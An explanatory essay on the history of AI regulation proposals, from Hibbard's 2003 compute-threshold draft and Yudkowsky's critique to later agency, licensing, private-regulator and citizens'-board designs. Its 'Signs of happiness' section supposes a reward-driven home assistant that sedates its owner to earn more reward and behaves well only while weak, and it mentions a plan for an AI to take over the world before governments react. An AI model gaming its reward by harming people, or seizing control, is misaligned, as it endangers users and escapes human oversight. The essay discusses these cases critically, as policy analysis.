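Hibbard listed some surprises that could ruin the plan. Quantum computing might let anyone with $100 million run 10^30 operations a second, or somebody might achieve human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations a second. In a third scenario, Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStations and hire a team to build an unsafe AI in a remote province of Kazakhstan. Hibbard argued that no plan could cover every case, so the strategy would have to adapt.

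He cared more about public consent than about the details. He wrote that people resist changes that others force on them, and that anyone who respects humanity enough to want it safe should also let it decide. He thought a safe outcome depended on a democratic government building the AI under pressure from a public movement, whether or not his rule worked.

Hibbard had met the challenge to be specific, since a court could apply much of this rule. But his definition of learning could exempt released language models, because developers usually train a model and then fix its weights before releasing it. A lawyer could argue that the released model no longer learns, although training it would have needed a licence. The happiness requirement, however, is too broad. Almost every current language model first learns to predict text, not to please anyone, so nearly all of them would break the rule,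 however harmless they were.

### How the threshold aged

In 2003, Hibbard's threshold of 10^15 operations a second looked remote. As an example of the kind of facility where machine intelligence might first appear, he pointed to a computer that ran at 4 × 10^13, one twenty-fifth of the threshold. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reports that the world's fastest supercomputer had reached about 10^16 by November 2012, ten times the threshold.

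A single chip can now exceed it. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip announced in 2024, has a published speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use to train AI. The comparison with Hibbard's limits is simple:

- His limit for a whole system was 10^15, and 2.25 × 10^15 ÷ 10^15 = 2.25. One chip is more than twice as fast as the system he wanted to license.
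- His looser limit for a single chip was 10^15 ÷ 1,000 = 10^12, which the B200 exceeds 2,250 times.
- His tighter chip limit was 10^15 ÷ 10,000 = 10^11, which it exceeds 22,500 times.

Hibbard thought 10^12 operations a second would be plenty for home use. He had read that the chip technology of the day would stop improving at about that speed, but it kept improving. Apple rates the AI circuits in the iPhone 15 Pro, released in 2023, at 35 trillion operations a second, which is 35 times the looser limit. Hibbard's ban on open sales would restrict the phone to inspected data centres.

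The draft also did not define an operation. Scientists usually rate supercomputers on 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise and slower. By that measure a B200 performs only about 4 × 10^13 operations per second, the same as the facility Hibbard cited. Reaching the threshold would take 25 of them, which would still fit in four ordinary AI servers with eight chips each. But the choice of arithmetic changes the result more than fiftyfold, so companies would have had good reason to dispute it.

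A higher number would not have solved the problem for long. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote two estimates of the human brain's computing capacity, 10^14 operations a second from the roboticist Hans Moravec and 10^17 from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Hibbard's guess fell between them. If he had chosen the higher figure, 45 B200s could now exceed it, at least in 16-bit arithmetic. Sotala and Yampolskiy also warn that nobody can reliably convert estimates for brains into ratings for computers.

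A developer could also get around a speed threshold by training on a machine half as fast for twice as long. Current compute thresholds close this loophole by counting the total computation used to train a model. Hibbard's rule would have needed an agency with the power to change N, and a procedure for doing so before new chips exceeded it.

### Signs of happiness

Yudkowsky objected mainly to the happiness requirement, which would reward the system for signs of happiness whether or not anyone was happy. He wrote that a drug that made everyone look blissful would satisfy it, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces.

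Suppose a company builds a home assistant that earns a reward whenever its camera sees the owner smile. While the assistant can do little more than play music and book restaurants, it will probably try to please him. If it can also order medicines, it may find that giving him a sedative earns more reward. Yudkowsky's most important point was that the design would seem to work while the AI was too weak to do anything drastic. An inspector in the design team could confirm that the happiness program was there and watch the system behave well, but would learn little about what the system would do with more power.

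Hibbard replied on 30 May that this was not how an intelligent mind worked. A baby, he argued, loves its mother for simple things such as warmth, milk and smiles, but as it learns, those feelings grow into a rich understanding of her. In the same way, an intelligent AI would come to connect human happiness with family, food, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He wrote that he liked hearing happiness in his wife's voice but was not tempted to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

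Hibbard was still unpersuaded two years later, when the institute used a similar example of an AI that fills the universe with little smiley faces. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he complained that the institute was imagining a superintelligence less able than an ordinary person to tell humans from dolls.

This misses the objection, which is that an AI might know that a mannequin is not a person and still have no reason to care, because its reward depends on the face. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, made this distinction in a friendly debate with Hibbard, *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). He agreed that a machine capable of destroying humanity could learn what people value, but "capability does not imply motivation". Hibbard's wife was safe because he already cared about her and not only about the sound of her voice. Hibbard's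 rule did not show how to build a machine that cared in that way.

Hibbard made a more modest claim in 2012. He argued that every reasonable person thinks human extinction is about the worst thing that could happen, so an AI that combined people's values in almost any sensible way would avoid it. Muehlhauser answered that some people think there are worse fates, and that many terrible futures leave humans alive, such as one in which machines keep everyone permanently drugged. Hibbard accepted part of the first point and changed his description of extinction from "maximally" negative to "nearly" so. He said he was more worried about an AI that served a small group of people.

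In his later work, Hibbard takes the original problem more seriously. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015), first released in 2014, discusses how an AI might corrupt the source of its own rewards. He suggests that the AI should judge the world at one time by the values people hold at another, so that it would gain nothing by drugging people tomorrow if they object today.

Hibbard also had a fair complaint, that Yudkowsky's argument could defeat any measurable definition of values. A law needs something measurable, and the institute's undefined terms gave inspectors nothing to check. The dispute exposed a dilemma for any regulator. A rule about visible signs of welfare is enforceable but may reward the wrong thing. If the rule instead covers people's true welfare, it has the right aim, but people will disagree about whether a system complies.

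Yudkowsky said that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would ban Hibbard's design. Hibbard replied that banning reinforcement learning would ensure safety "by eliminating intelligence". He exaggerated, since many useful programs do not use reinforcement learning. But developers now train most leading language models partly with it, so such a ban would have harmed the industry severely.

### Whether legislators could judge

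Yudkowsky also objected to the people who would write the rules. "Congress is not capable of understanding how little it knows," he wrote. He thought democracy had known flaws, which would be fatal in this case, and that voting gave people an illusion of infallibility.

Hibbard thanked Yudkowsky for his honesty and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute. This sharp reply addressed who had the right to decide, but Yudkowsky had asked who was able to. Hibbard gave a better answer in his message of 26 May. He argued that governments employ many very clever people, such as the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb or who look for cures for diseases, and that a law can make designers responsible for proving that their work is safe, so legislators would not have to understand the designs themselves.

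Experience with other technologies supports his argument up to a point. The lay board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reached a sensible judgement about recombinant DNA after hearing scientists on both sides. But those scientists could test whether their bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and no expert in 2003 could run a similar test on a superintelligence. Putting the burden of proof on designers works only if somebody knows what would count as proof.

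Hibbard (2006), in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, also thought Yudkowsky's own alternative very unlikely to work. He understood the institute's plan as building a friendly AI before anyone else and letting it take over the world before governments could react. He had pointed out in 2005 that the institute was competing with Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense, and that if it did succeed, the government would take over the project. As a precedent he cited George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977 and was ordered to keep it secret under threat of prison. The government lifted that order in 1978 after protests, so the case also shows that public pressure can work.

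By 2012 the institute had softened its tone. Muehlhauser doubted that the public could make wise decisions about something so complicated, but added that intelligent, well-educated experts might think just as poorly. Hibbard pointed to the successes of the environmental, consumer safety, civil rights and arms control movements. He hoped a movement for AI could grow out of existing worries about privacy and about workers whose skills had become obsolete.

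### What later rules have in common with the draft

No later law has included a requirement like Hibbard's happiness requirement, but much of the regulatory system he proposed around it resembles current policies and proposals. He used computing power to decide which systems to cover, as some AI laws now do. His inspectors would have worked within design teams, like today's embedded evaluators, but with the power to stop a project from going ahead. The United States now restricts exports of advanced AI chips, partly because so few companies can make them, and people who want an "IAEA for AI" are asking for roughly the body he described.

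There is little sign that lawmakers borrowed any of this from an old email. They probably arrived at the same tools because they faced the same problem. Computers can be seen and counted, chip factories are rare, and nobody can yet read an AI's goals from its design.

### AI designers as humanity's agents

In his 2014 book, Hibbard shifted his main argument from unsafe machines to political risks, which he considered the greatest. He believed researchers would solve the technical problems. He imagined a company called Omniscience that supplies everyone with a talking, phone-like electronic companion. The companions all connect to a central AI that learns who influences whom and how ideas spread. Its model of society is too complicated for any human to understand, so the chief executive gives up and tells the AI to maximise profits.

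The people in charge of such a system would face enormous temptation, and Hibbard looked for a principle that would restrain them. His argument has four steps:

1. In a complex society, people rely on specialists to act for them. Politicians act for voters, and company managers act for shareholders.
2. Anyone who acts for others may start to serve himself instead. The main protection is transparency, so that the people he represents can see what he is doing.
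3. AI more capable than humans would affect everyone more deeply than any earlier technology. Its designers, and the people who control the money and computers, therefore represent the interests of all humanity.
4. Law and public opinion should recognise them as humanity's agents, and the design and management of AI should be open to the public.

He wanted the results of safety tests published too, so that people could make informed decisions about policy.

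The third step is the weakest. A shareholder can vote to remove a manager, and the manager took the job knowing whom he worked for. AI designers affect people, but nobody appointed them to represent humanity. A chemical factory also affects its neighbours without being their agent, yet the law can make it tell them what it stores. The risk alone can therefore justify a duty of openness, which is a simpler argument and gives Hibbard most of what he wanted.

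Openness also has drawbacks that he did not weigh fully. Publishing test results lets outsiders check a company's claims, but publishing a complete design could help a careless or hostile group copy it. The public also needs somebody who can act on what it learns. Hibbard had proposed an agency for that purpose in 2003, and transparency is more useful with such an agency than as a substitute for one.

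### Grants and peer review

John McGinnis, an American law professor, proposed in 2010 that the government speed up research on friendly AI and not regulate AI at all. His model was the National Institutes of Health. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would review proposals and fund projects that both advanced AI and included proper safeguards. He thought peer review could deal with technical questions that no official could write into a rule.

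According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, McGinnis was also one of several writers who thought countries could develop advanced AI in secret more easily than nuclear weapons. If one country held back, its rivals might work faster to get ahead. Grants avoid that problem because they help safer projects without slowing anyone down.

The panels can also revise their view of what counts as a good safeguard every year, while Hibbard's N might have stayed in a statute for decades. But a funding agency can influence only people who want its money, as the NIH had found with recombinant DNA, and AI companies that spend billions of dollars on data centres have little need of a grant. The panels would also face Yudkowsky's problem in a milder form, since they would have to recognise which projects were safe.

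Funding safety research is compatible with regulation. The research could produce the tests that an inspector needs, and the inspector could make companies use them.

### A survey of the proposals

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy reviewed the debate in a survey published online in December 2014. They wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide range of tasks. They were "generally supportive" of regulation but thought the best approach remained unclear. They included regulation among the most promising responses for the medium term. In the long term, they put more hope in AIs that learn human values or have human-like minds.

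They supported it because countries had successfully regulated many other technologies by international agreement, and because an arms race over AGI seemed one of the worst possible outcomes. Sotala worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was now called, so by then at least one of its researchers was willing to support regulation in print.

The survey describes Hibbard's call for international regulation as short on detail, citing his 2005 paper rather than the 2003 draft. It calls Grant Wilson's proposal possibly the most detailed. Wilson wanted a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research caused a "reasonable level of concern". If they decided that it did, member states would have to regulate the research or even prohibit it temporarily. This avoids Hibbard's trouble with a fixed number, but it makes the choice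 of experts very important. The American judge Richard Posner had suggested a federal board that could forbid scientific projects that posed an undue risk to human survival.

Sotala and Yampolskiy found several obstacles to any such scheme. There is no clear line between ordinary AI and AGI, so it would be hard to define what a law covered. A single country that refused to cooperate might cause a catastrophe. Interest groups would lobby over the rules, and researchers who thought the danger exaggerated might obey the letter of the law and ignore its purpose. Regulators would therefore have to persuade the people who build AI as well as the governments that oversee them.

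Timing was another obstacle. In 2014 most academics did not see AGI as a serious threat, and the survey described regulation as unlikely in the near future. Goertzel and a co-author had suggested that governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement as hard to ignore as the Soviet satellite had been in 1957. They feared that full human-level AI might then arrive before diplomats finished negotiating a treaty.

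## Proposals for a public AI regulator since 2014

Hibbard's 2003 draft put nearly every power over advanced AI into one government scheme. From 2014, American lawyers and computer scientists proposed agencies with narrower jobs, such as advising other officials, investigating accidents or approving products before sale. In 2023, witnesses asked the US Senate for licensing of the most powerful systems, which was closer to Hibbard's idea.

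The designs are easiest to compare by applying them to a single product. Suppose a company sells an assistant for elderly people who live alone, which runs on a large language model rented from a bigger firm. The assistant reads users' hospital letters, reminds them to take their pills, orders their repeat prescriptions and pays for them from their bank accounts. It does well in tests, but a few months after launch it misreads a letter and orders double the right dose for one customer, who ends up in hospital.

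### Advice and accident investigation

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, began *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014) with Toyota drivers who said their cars had accelerated on their own. The federal road safety agency found that floor mats could trap the pedals, but some experts suspected the software. The agency could not analyze the software without help, so it asked NASA, which cleared the software in 2011. Calo thought the government could not keep relying on NASA engineers to examine cars.

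Legislators were also short of expertise. Calo's Brookings paper recounts how Nevada passed the first law on driverless cars in 2011 and defined them as cars in which AI replaced a human operator in any way. That definition covered existing cars that brake automatically to avoid a collision, so the law would have put heavy obligations on ordinary models. The state had to repeal and replace the definition.

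Calo's commission would be a small group of engineers, lawyers and policy experts. It would advise agencies, legislators and courts, and fund research. At first it would not make rules or punish anyone. In the case of the medicine assistant, the commission could explain to health officials how a language model misreads a letter, but it could not stop the product from going on sale.

Calo also wanted the commission to promote the robotics industry. This would do little harm in a body that only gives advice, but he hoped the commission would become the core of an agency that could one day regulate "in earnest". It would then have a dual mandate, regulating an industry it had spent years promoting. In Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, a critic cited bureaucratic precedent and doubted that Calo's good intentions would be enough.

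In *The dangers of faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms requires independent oversight* (2016), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a national algorithm safety board. He pointed to a recent crash of a driverless car and to the algorithms that now run finance, healthcare and transport. According to Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars*, the board would review how these programs work, investigate their failures and tell the public what it found.

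Shneiderman's main model was the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. Congress made the board fully independent in the 1970s so that it could criticise the transport department. It can demand evidence but cannot enforce its recommendations. Shneiderman's lecture slides, *Algorithmic Accountability* (Shneiderman, 2017), list subpoenas and the power to enforce recommendations among the points to settle. They also add review at the planning stage and continuous monitoring to the investigation of accidents.

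After the overdose, such a board could collect the letter, the assistant's records and the exact version of the model. If it found that the model confused two ways of writing a dose, every company that rented the same model could check for the fault. But somebody would first have to notice the overdose, which is harder than noticing a plane crash because an old woman's overdose may look like ordinary illness. In 2023 the US government's advisory committee on AI called for a reporting system like the one that collects reports of medicines' side effects. This would help with cases like the overdose, but less when an algorithm wrongly turns people down for loans, because most of them would never know the decision was wrong.

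### Certification and approval

Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer, wanted an agency that would look at products in advance but could not ban them. Scherer, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), called his draft law the Artificial Intelligence Development Act. It would work through the fear of lawsuits:

1. A developer tests its system in a closed environment, under rules that might forbid network connections or very powerful computers. Harm during this testing does not attract the stricter liability below.
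2. It sends the agency the test results, the complete source code and anything else that bears on safety. The agency runs its own tests.
3. If the system passes, an injured person who sues must prove that somebody was negligent.
4. If the developer never sought a certificate, or failed to get one, the injured person need not prove carelessness. She can recover all her losses from any company in the chain, which must then sue the others for their shares.

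If the overdose cost the customer $300,000 and the assistant had no certificate, she could claim the full sum from its maker, the firm that supplied the language model, or the shop. A cautious retailer would refuse to stock uncertified assistants, so the agency would not have to ban them. If the assistant was certified and nobody had been careless, she would get nothing. Scherer proposes a public fund for people who win their case against insolvent companies, but it would not cover someone harmed by a fault that the agency also missed.

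Scherer divided the work according to what each institution does well. Legislators would set the law's aims and ratify the agency's definition of AI, since that definition fixes its jurisdiction. Specialists at the agency would judge safety, because juries see one accident at a time and hear experts hired by the two sides. Courts would decide who pays, and whether a company had altered a product after certification. Developers update AI systems constantly, which would bring the courts many such cases, so Scherer suggested a quick procedure for certifying new versions, like the one for generic drugs.

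The threat of liability only deters companies that can pay damages, and only from harms that would leave somebody able to sue. Scherer accepted that a catastrophic risk might call for something stricter, like the approval process for new medicines.

Tutt (2017) proposed exactly that, an "FDA for algorithms". Andrew Tutt, also a lawyer, wanted to give the regulator its powers without waiting for disasters. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) got much of its power after disasters. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, without testing it, and more than 100 people died, most of them children. Congress passed a law the next year that let the agency review drugs before sale. Around 1960 the agency held up approval of thalidomide, which caused terrible birth defects in countries that had allowed it, and Congress tightened the rules again.

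His agency would sort algorithms into five types, from fixed instructions (type 0) through those whose behaviour nobody can predict or explain (type 2) to systems that improve themselves (type 4). Most software would face no scrutiny. For the rest, the agency could set standards, order disclosure or, for the most dangerous uses, require approval before sale. It could approve a product for one purpose only. The medicine assistant is a type 2 system that handles drugs, so its maker would probably have to prove it safe before selling it, and might get approval for reminders but not for orders.

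Proof of safety could be hard to supply. One of Tutt's sample standards requires a self-driving car to have, with 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If a test fleet drives *n* miles without a fatal accident, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. Meeting the standard would therefore take at least 265 million miles or so (3 ÷ 1.13 × 100 million). A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night cover about 22 million miles a year, so the trial would take 12 years, and longer if there were a fatal accident. The software would be obsolete by then. When the harm is rare, limited approval with monitoring afterwards looks more practical than a full trial.

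### Licences for the most capable models

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and could withdraw the licence from a company that broke its safety standards. Asked where to draw the line, he said that computing power would be the easiest measure, but he also suggested using capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create a biological agent. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before large-scale deployment. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, disagreed with both and wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

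Two members of the subcommittee, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for a law that September. They proposed that an independent body license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition.

A licence of this kind would apply to a different company from the one that needs Tutt's approval. The firm that trained the language model would need the licence, and inspectors might ask whether the model could help a terrorist. They might never examine the maker of the medicine assistant. Inspecting the model's developer is the wrong way to prevent an overdose, since the danger came from connecting a fairly reliable model to a pharmacy. It makes more sense when a model can help to make a weapon, because that model is dangerous in any product.

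### Private regulators under public licence

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, doubt that any government agency could keep up with AI. They argue that officials lack the skill to turn legal aims into technical requirements, and that if officials leave the job to industry standards bodies, as most governments have done, unelected people make choices about values.

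Under their scheme, the government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator. The maker of the medicine assistant might choose one whose software samples thousands of orders a day and checks them against patients' prescriptions. The government audits the regulators, and one that let too many bad orders through could lose its licence. A regulator could work in several countries and adapt to each government's targets.

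A regulator whose customers choose it has a reason to be lenient. Bond sellers pay the credit rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many of the mortgage investments that collapsed in 2008. Hadfield and Clark's earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), addresses this by having the government set the public goals, so that private regulators compete over matters such as cost rather than over how well they achieve those goals. That works if officials can measure the result. They can count wrong prescriptions, but until a catastrophe happens, a lax regulator and a strict one would have the same record on catastrophes. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that the model will not suit every case. Clark's employer is also one of the companies that would be choosing a regulator.

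### International designs

A national agency has no power over a model trained abroad. *We, the Robots?* (Chesterman, 2022) covers proposals ranging from rules for single technologies to a new international agency. The best known is an "IAEA for AI", a version of which Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed in May 2023, a few days after he appeared in the Senate. The authority could inspect projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how companies released the results. It would oversee only the largest models, not the products that run on them, such as a medicine assistant.

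Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent modern AI, suggested a network of non-profit public laboratories the same year. They would answer to several governments and study how to make AI safe and how to defend people against dangerous systems built by others. He wanted several laboratories because a government might take over a single one, or it might make a serious mistake. The laboratories could provide regulators with experts who did not work for AI companies, but would have no regulatory powers themselves. To be useful, they would also have to work on very capable AI, and they would need outside oversight.

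Neither design gives voters much say, since diplomats and scientists would run both. Some campaigners therefore want a parliamentary assembly to supervise any global AI authority. The Council of Europe has such an assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, who question officials and elect the judges of the European Court of Human Rights. A world assembly could question the head of an AI authority in public, which government delegates have little reason to do. But it would also include members from countries without free elections, and its founders would have to decide whether countries with very different populations, such as India and Iceland, get the same number of seats.

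| Design | Main powers | Who decides | Scope test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calo's robotics commission | Advice and research money | Engineers, lawyers and policy experts | Machines and software that act on the world |
| Shneiderman's safety board | Review, monitoring, investigation | An independent board | Algorithms in important services, especially after a failure |
| Scherer's agency | Voluntary certificates that limit liability | Specialists, under a board that the legislature approves | The agency's definition of AI, which the legislature ratifies |
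| Tutt's "FDA for algorithms" | Standards, disclosure, approval before sale | A single expert agency | How predictable, explainable and dangerous the algorithm is |
| Senate licensing proposals | Licences that the agency can withdraw | A new federal body | Capability or compute, plus some high-risk uses |
| Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets | Private monitoring and penalties | Government sets results, private regulators choose methods | Whatever industries and results the government names |
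| "IAEA for AI" | Inspections, audits, limits on release | An international authority | Capability or compute threshold |
| Bengio's laboratories | Research only | Scientists who answer to several governments | None |
| Parliamentary assembly | Public questioning of a global authority | Members of national parliaments | Whatever the authority covers |

### Choices that experts cannot make

Most of these designs leave the central judgement to specialists. The American legal scholars Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Aziz Huq think this overlooks much of what people will disagree about. In *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Knight Institute, 2022), they argue that an AI system is a public policy made up of software and the staff, screens and appeal procedures around it.

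Their main example is a program that Michigan introduced in 2013 to find fraud in claims for unemployment benefits. It falsely accused 40,000 people. The state had only 12 employees to sort out such accusations, so the program's predictions were usually final, even though people could in theory correct them. An engineer who studied only the code would have missed this. The governor wanted to cut spending, and both the program's settings and the small staff served that aim, but few voters could have recognized it from a formula.

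No amount of skill would have produced the correct setting, because a program that accuses fewer innocent people will normally let more cheats through. The medicine assistant has the same problem. A cautious setting might hold back 200 good orders a month and stop all five bad ones, while a relaxed setting might hold back 20 good orders but let two bad ones through. Engineers can measure these effects, but they cannot say whether 180 late prescriptions are worse than two overdoses. A patient with epilepsy may answer differently from one who takes vitamins.

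Cuéllar and Huq conclude that regulators should ask what policy a system carries out before asking whether it breaches anyone's rights. Their reason is that a right belongs to one person, while a change to the system helps some people and hurts others. They would require owners of AI systems to disclose what the systems do and to whom, and they trust an organised public more than any new agency. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* argues that regulating AI by its risks, as most governments have chosen to do, is already a choice of values and brings problems that other fields have had with the same approach.

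Scherer's plan partly meets this objection because elected legislators set the purposes. Hadfield and Clark's plan does too, because governments set the results. But phrases like "aligned with human interests", one of Scherer's purposes, leave nearly all the hard choices to the staff.

A deeper difficulty arises if AI can change what the public wants. When a government asks people how to regulate a news feed, the people it asks get their news from that feed. Cuéllar and Huq discuss two forms of this worry. The first is that AI makes people believe false things, so their votes no longer express their own views. They cite an estimate by the researcher Philip Howard that targeted advertising may have changed 8 million votes in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. That would be nearly a quarter of all the votes, which is hard to believe. The second is that a few companies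 may have the power to decide which options people think about at all.

They take both seriously but reply that people can be influenced without being controlled. Advertising, schooling and government have always shaped people's preferences, and a person who sees a conspiracy theory on Facebook can still look elsewhere. They consider the ordinary obstacles to regulation worse: lobbying, trade secrets, fear of losing to China, and a shortage of experts in government. They also see a paradox, because only a strong state can regulate AI, but such a state can also turn AI on its own citizens.

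Their reply was about news feeds, and they wrote it months before ChatGPT came out. It is weaker for a product like the medicine assistant. If the assistant's owner also asks it about politics, and it looks up the other sources for her, looking elsewhere takes more effort than it did on Facebook. The assistant's influence would still not amount to control, but a regulator that relied on surveys of users would have to ask those users what the product had told them.

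### One agency or many

Cuéllar and Huq also think a single AI regulator would not work. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and nobody put one agency in charge of everything that uses electricity. Courts, benefit offices and state governments will all have to deal with AI anyway, and many of them already have the legal powers. The FDA, for example, regulates medical devices, and by 2022 it had approved more than 30 AI algorithms for use in clinics. Niskanen Center's *Whither Algorithmic Accountability* adds that harms don't require new technology-specific rules if existing rules can address them. It warns that delay can also cause deaths, since human drivers caused more than 37,000 deaths on American roads in 2016.

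Tutt replied to most of these objections. The same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly a plane, and two agencies could then judge it by different standards, with neither learning from the other's work. He borrowed an argument from Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren about consumer loans before the 2008 crisis. Bank regulators had the authority to protect borrowers but little interest in doing so, and the Federal Trade Commission, which was interested, lacked the authority. Sector regulators might neglect algorithms in the same way. He did not think a central agency had to replace them, and he noted that two agencies are harder to capture than one.

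Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) argue in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the law should regulate AI as a technology as well as its applications, because some of its risks extend beyond any one use.

The example of the medicine assistant suggests that both sides are partly right. Health officials know what a double dose does, while a new AI agency would have to learn it. Bank regulators likewise know about payments. But neither would see that the language model behind the assistant also runs a hundred other products with the same fault, or be able to test whether the model was capable of something worse. Sector regulators are best placed to judge uses, and there is a good case for one central body that examines general-purpose models and lends its experts to the other regulators. The position Montgomery took in the Senate works for regulating uses but doesn't provide a way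 to examine the models themselves.

Another objection to licences is that they protect the companies that already have them. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a firm with sales of $5 billion spends 0.1 per cent of its sales on it, while a start-up may spend all its money. Altman, the most prominent person asking for licences, ran the leading company, which strengthened this objection. He said that the rules should spare small firms and open-source projects below the threshold. That protects them only while the threshold keeps pace with ordinary computers, which Hibbard's threshold failed to do. Scherer's certificate is voluntary and so less burdensome, but a start-up without one would face strict liability.

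Large companies can also become too comfortable with a regulator. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns that approval could turn into "check-box certification", distract from powers that existing agencies could already use, and enable regulatory capture. Tutt acknowledged the risk of capture but thought the alternative was incoherence and inaction. His model was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which he called remarkably nimble. In February 2025 its acting director told staff to stop nearly all their work, which shows that a powerful single agency can also fail because a president dislikes it.

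### Proposals of 2025 and 2026

Most of the designs that still appear in bills target the largest models or use private inspectors. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, instead of the new licensing body in their 2023 framework. Developers would have to take part before releasing an advanced system, and those that released one without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill defines advanced systems by a threshold of 10^26 total training operations, whereas Hibbard's limit was on speed.

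California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, combined Hadfield and Clark's private regulators with something like Scherer's liability rule. The state would have approved independent organisations to certify AI systems, and certified developers would have had some protection if an injured person sued. The bill did not pass that year. Hadfield and Clark published a revised version of their own proposal in a law journal in 2026. They point out that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry, supported a market in AI testing companies in 2024.

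Shneiderman called for a safety board again in a later essay, according to Maryland Today. A board that investigates accidents could work alongside almost any of the other proposed regulators, since it would not take over their decisions. Tutt's full proposal, a single agency to approve dangerous algorithms of every kind, has fewer visible backers in Congress. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill does include his demand for proof of safety before release, but only for the biggest models.

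## Citizens' boards and assemblies since 2016

Congress has not created any of the AI regulators that American lawyers and computer scientists have proposed since 2014. But some cities and counties have passed laws that let residents examine surveillance technology before the police and other departments use it. New York City has tried to oversee algorithms in its own offices and in hiring. Since 2023, AI companies and governments have asked groups of ordinary people how AI should behave, usually without promising to follow the groups' advice.

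### How a surveillance ordinance works

Santa Clara County in California passed the first law of this kind in 2016, according to EFF, a digital rights group. By February 2020 there were 15, by the count in S.T.O.P.'s *New CCOPS on the Beat*. The details differ, but NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, from the American association of criminal defence lawyers, finds that most have the same basic steps. Suppose the police in Oakland, California, want new cameras that read number plates:

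1. The police write an impact report on the cameras' benefits and risks, and a use policy that says who may search the data and how long the police will keep it.
2. The city's Privacy Advisory Commission, a board of volunteers, discusses both documents in public and makes a recommendation. Most cities have no such board.
3. The city council hears from the public, weighs the benefits against the costs and the threat to civil liberties, and votes.
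4. Every year the police report on how they used the cameras and what they achieved. The commission can then advise the council to let the use continue, stop it or change the policy, as the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) sets out.
5. If the city breaks the law, residents can sue.

Whether an ordinance covers a device usually depends on the device's purpose. San Francisco's ordinance covers equipment and software "designed, or primarily intended" to collect information that someone could link to a person or group. This definition is so broad that a device for anonymously counting people entering a park has to go through the same procedure as a drone that can recognise faces.

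New York City's law, passed in June 2020, is much weaker. The council can make the police report their surveillance tools but cannot veto them, according to Lawfare. An early assessment, summarised in Hogan Lovells' *Surveillance report*, found that the New York police had barely complied. It also found big gains in transparency in "successful" places, a nearly circular finding, and concluded that it was too soon to judge many of the others.

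### Oakland's commission

In 2013 Oakland quietly planned to link more than 700 cameras, including some in schools and public housing, to number plate readers and facial recognition software. After residents protested, the city council limited the system to the port and airport, and in January 2016 it set up a permanent nine-member commission. According to the Policing Project's *Oakland prioritizes front-end accountability on privacy and surveillance*, its members are privacy advocates, technologists and lawyers. They are therefore more expert than the lay board that judged genetic engineering in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and more likely to start out suspicious of surveillance.

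At the commission's second meeting, a deputy police chief explained in public for the first time how the force located people's phones with devices that imitate phone masts, which it had used since 2006. The commission wrote a policy that required a warrant, and the council adopted it. The commission also uncovered a little-known agreement with the federal immigration agency, and the council ended it. In 2019, Oakland banned city departments from using facial recognition.

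Number plate readers were harder to oversee. The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) reports that the commission's chair, Brian Hofer, had been asking for records on them since 2019. Some eventually arrived and showed that the FBI had unrestricted access to the scans. The police also admitted keeping scans for two years, although their own policy set a limit of six months, and doing no audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018. The commission advised the council to suspend the readers for two years, but a council committee instead told the police to hand over the missing documents. The police did not produce all of them, and Hofer sued the city as a private citizen.

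The city's privacy officer blamed misunderstandings and thought everyone was doing their best. Even if he was right, the volunteers had no lawyer or investigator of their own and depended on the police for their facts. Hofer concluded that the model could not work without an inspector general who had access to the data.

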